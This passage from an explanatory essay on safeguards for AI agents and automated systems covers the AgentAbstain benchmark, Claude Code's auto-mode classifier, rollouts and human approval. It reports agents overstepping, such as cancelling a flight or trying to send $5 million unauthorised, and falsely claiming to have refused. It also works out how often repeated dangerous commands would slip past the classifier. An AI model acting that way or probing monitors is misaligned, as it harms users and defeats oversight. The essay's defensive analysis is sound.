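where α sets the strength of the push. The best settings reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

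However, random directions did about as well as the learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, the learned direction for judgement biases lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111 on average. None of the eight comparisons between learned and random directions showed a reliable difference. Most of the improvement may therefore come from simply disturbing the model. A disturbed model can get a good bias score without judging any better, as would a model that always picks option 6.

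The side effects are also larger than they first appear. Llama lost less than one percentage point on 25 tests of general ability, but Huang and colleagues ran those tests at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Llama's larger reduction came at strengths of 1.6 to 3. Qwen, which they tested at 2.2 for judgement biases, lost 19 points on average. No setting they tested greatly reduced judgement biases while leaving abilities intact.

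Training may do better, although the closest evidence concerns prejudice rather than errors of judgement. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five psychological techniques against stereotyping into examples, training data and instructions for a model to revise its own answer. The best methods reduced average bias to as little as 2%, while the models kept 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. These results do not show whether such techniques would also reduce anchoring.

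A lender can prevent anchoring on the list price more simply by leaving it out of the program's input. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number removed only about a tenth of the anchoring effect. But list prices carry real information. The lender could recover some of it by comparing the finished valuation with the list price and sending cases with large differences to an appraiser.

### Checking before acting

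An agent could avoid many serious errors by confirming where it is and what it may touch before it changes anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask.

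Each pair of tasks has one in which the agent should act and one in which it should not. An agent passes the pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted and 59% of the time when they should not have.

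Two of the findings especially weaken the hope that agents will be careful when it matters. The models held back no more reliably on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report. And in 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the work, the model had already received that reason and carried on anyway.

The order of steps caused some of the damage. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused. Three models tried to send $5 million they should not have sent, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

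These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all tasks contain a reason to stop. Another limitation is that language models wrote the tasks, although three human annotators rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed. Newer models were not consistently better. Recent Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but held back less well.

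Asking also takes up a person's time. Suppose one task in 100 hides a reason to stop, and an agent asks a question in 80% of those tasks and in 5% of the rest. Over 1,000 tasks, it asks 8 useful questions and about 50 unnecessary ones. A lookup, by contrast, usually takes a program seconds. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents with incomplete instructions, separates questions from lookups by counting only explicit requests to a user or controller as clarification.

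A developer can limit the number of questions by requiring checks only before actions that are hard to undo, and by enforcing that rule outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe a design by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a checkpoint blocks a command if the instructions, evidence or authority for it is missing. The agent must then ask, check or hand over the task. At PocketOS, such a checkpoint could have required the agent to look up which environments shared the volume.

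### Halts, limits and delays

Stock markets have used automatic halts the longest. After the flash crash, American regulators revised the halts that cover the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

A 7% fall in the index halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index still closed down more than 7%. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so this doesn't show that they failed.

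A halt can also hasten selling. If traders expect the market to close after a slightly larger fall, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell at once, and those sales push prices towards the limit. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so once trading resumed after the halt, a small further fall would close the market. Shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rule was probably not the only cause.

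Slowing down matters less for a coding agent working alone than for trading agents, which have to act faster than their rivals. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews riskier commands before they run and can block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent must stop and consult its user after three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends.

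The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter judges each command, and a slower stage reasons about those the filter flags.

| | Harmless commands wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching commands missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system far less annoying but less safe. If misses are independent, a 17% miss rate gives an agent that keeps trying different dangerous commands a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting one through before three blocks in a row stop it. A harmless session would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 commands. The miss rates are rough because the test included only 52 overreaching commands.

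Rate limits give people time to find an error before it is repeated many times. A lender whose program can value 36,000 houses an hour could let it approve only 50 loans an hour. At an error rate of 5%, an hour's delay in noticing a fault leads to two or three bad loans instead of up to 1,800. The limit causes no delays while demand stays below it, but it holds up sound loans on a busy day.

A mandatory delay works similarly. If the lender approves loans at once but pays them out a day later, it can cancel any bad loan it discovers in the meantime. However, the delay will cause some borrowers to lose a house to a faster buyer. Sometimes a delay is also dangerous, as it was at Tempe.

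### Making each error cheaper

Narrow permissions limit what a wrong command can affect. The most thorough limit is a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can work without touching anything outside. Anthropic notes that a sandbox takes a lot of upkeep because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

People often undo narrow permissions because the restrictions get in the way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that approved some commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

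An agent needs less supervision when its actions are easy to reverse. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside a project without review, because version control keeps the earlier text and people can inspect the changes. Deletion can work the same way if the system hides the data first and destroys it later. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $50,000, and people notice 95% of such mistakes within two days. A two-day delay cuts the expected loss from $50,000 to $2,500, plus the cost of the interruption. The owner has to pay for two more days of storage and make an exception for data that must disappear at once, such as leaked passwords.

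Backups help only if the same error can't destroy them too. If each of two copies has a 1% chance of loss and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If both copies are on one volume and the main risk is that somebody deletes the volume, the chance is close to 1%. A separate backup costs more to store and may be slower to restore, but one saved PocketOS's data.

A lower speed shortens a machine's stopping distance and softens any impact. The car that needed 29 metres to brake from 45 mph needs only 14 from 31 mph, and a collision at the lower speed has half the energy. The tradeoff is that a 10-minute trip takes about 14 minutes. A cap on a robot arm's force protects people even when the software has misidentified what the arm is touching, though the arm can then no longer lift heavy loads. But limiting the wrong action can do harm, as Uber's limit on automatic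 braking did.

### Keeping errors apart

Buying models from several companies removes only some of the errors they share, so operators also need other ways to keep one fault from reaching every system at once, such as releasing updates gradually. Suppose a new version of driving software has a fault that causes an incident every 100,000 miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have three incidents a day. If the company installs the update on 30 cars first, it can expect about one incident in the first 33 days, compared with about 100 if it updated every car. The drawback is that the other 2,970 cars also get good updates, including safety fixes, a month late.

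Another safeguard is to keep a checker from reading the reasoning of the system it checks. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that a persuasive rationalisation from the agent can't sway it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught fewer overreaching commands when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results.

The restriction also means that if an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Hiding the explanation doesn't remove errors that both models would make anyway. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Agents that overstep often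 make the same mistake about what their users want.

### Why human approval often fails

Requiring a person to approve each action, seemingly the most obvious safeguard, often fails because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) that explains this bias and complacency about machines together, in terms of attention.

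Human reviewers let some AI mistakes through partly because correcting them takes effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Anchoring adds to the problem, because approval screens nearly always show the machine's proposal first. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

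Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

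Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have worked hardly better than using the classifier alone. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier let through, so the share of commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, and every request would still have interrupted somebody.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own live database. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over the session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of individual requests in real use. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

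A reviewer's habit of saying yes is also a reasonable response to experience. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Carefully reviewing all 1,000 requests to find the dangerous one, at 20 seconds each, would take more than five and a half hours. If requests arrive every second, a careful reviewer falls another 19 seconds behind with each one.

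Requiring approval also removes much of an agent's benefit. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command. By Anthropic's count, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have been the quickest to adopt it.

People may review better when they have fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of that difference must be taste, since a plan gives people more to dislike than a single request does. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This saves attention but depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and an agent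 that has mistaken a guess for a fact will not flag it as uncertain.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the type of oversight to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved, monitor the rest for exceptions, and review overall results. A lender might have an appraiser approve every loan over $1 million and watch for unusual valuations among the others. Monitoring depends on people staying vigilant, and the operator at Tempe did not. Still, experienced users of Claude Code seem to move toward this approach on their own. They approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

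For the loans that do need approval, the lender can reduce anchoring by having the appraiser value the house before she sees the program's figure or the list price. That costs as much as an ordinary appraisal, so it makes sense only for large loans and a random sample of the rest.

An organisation can also measure whether its reviewers actually check the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that the system will block if a reviewer approves them. If a reviewer approves a 40-page contract in two seconds, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

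Where people step in only when something goes wrong, the same source recommends measuring how quickly they acknowledge an alarm, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the system does in the meantime. Cruise's remote staff would have done well on acknowledging the alarm, but the taxi was moving again before they connected.
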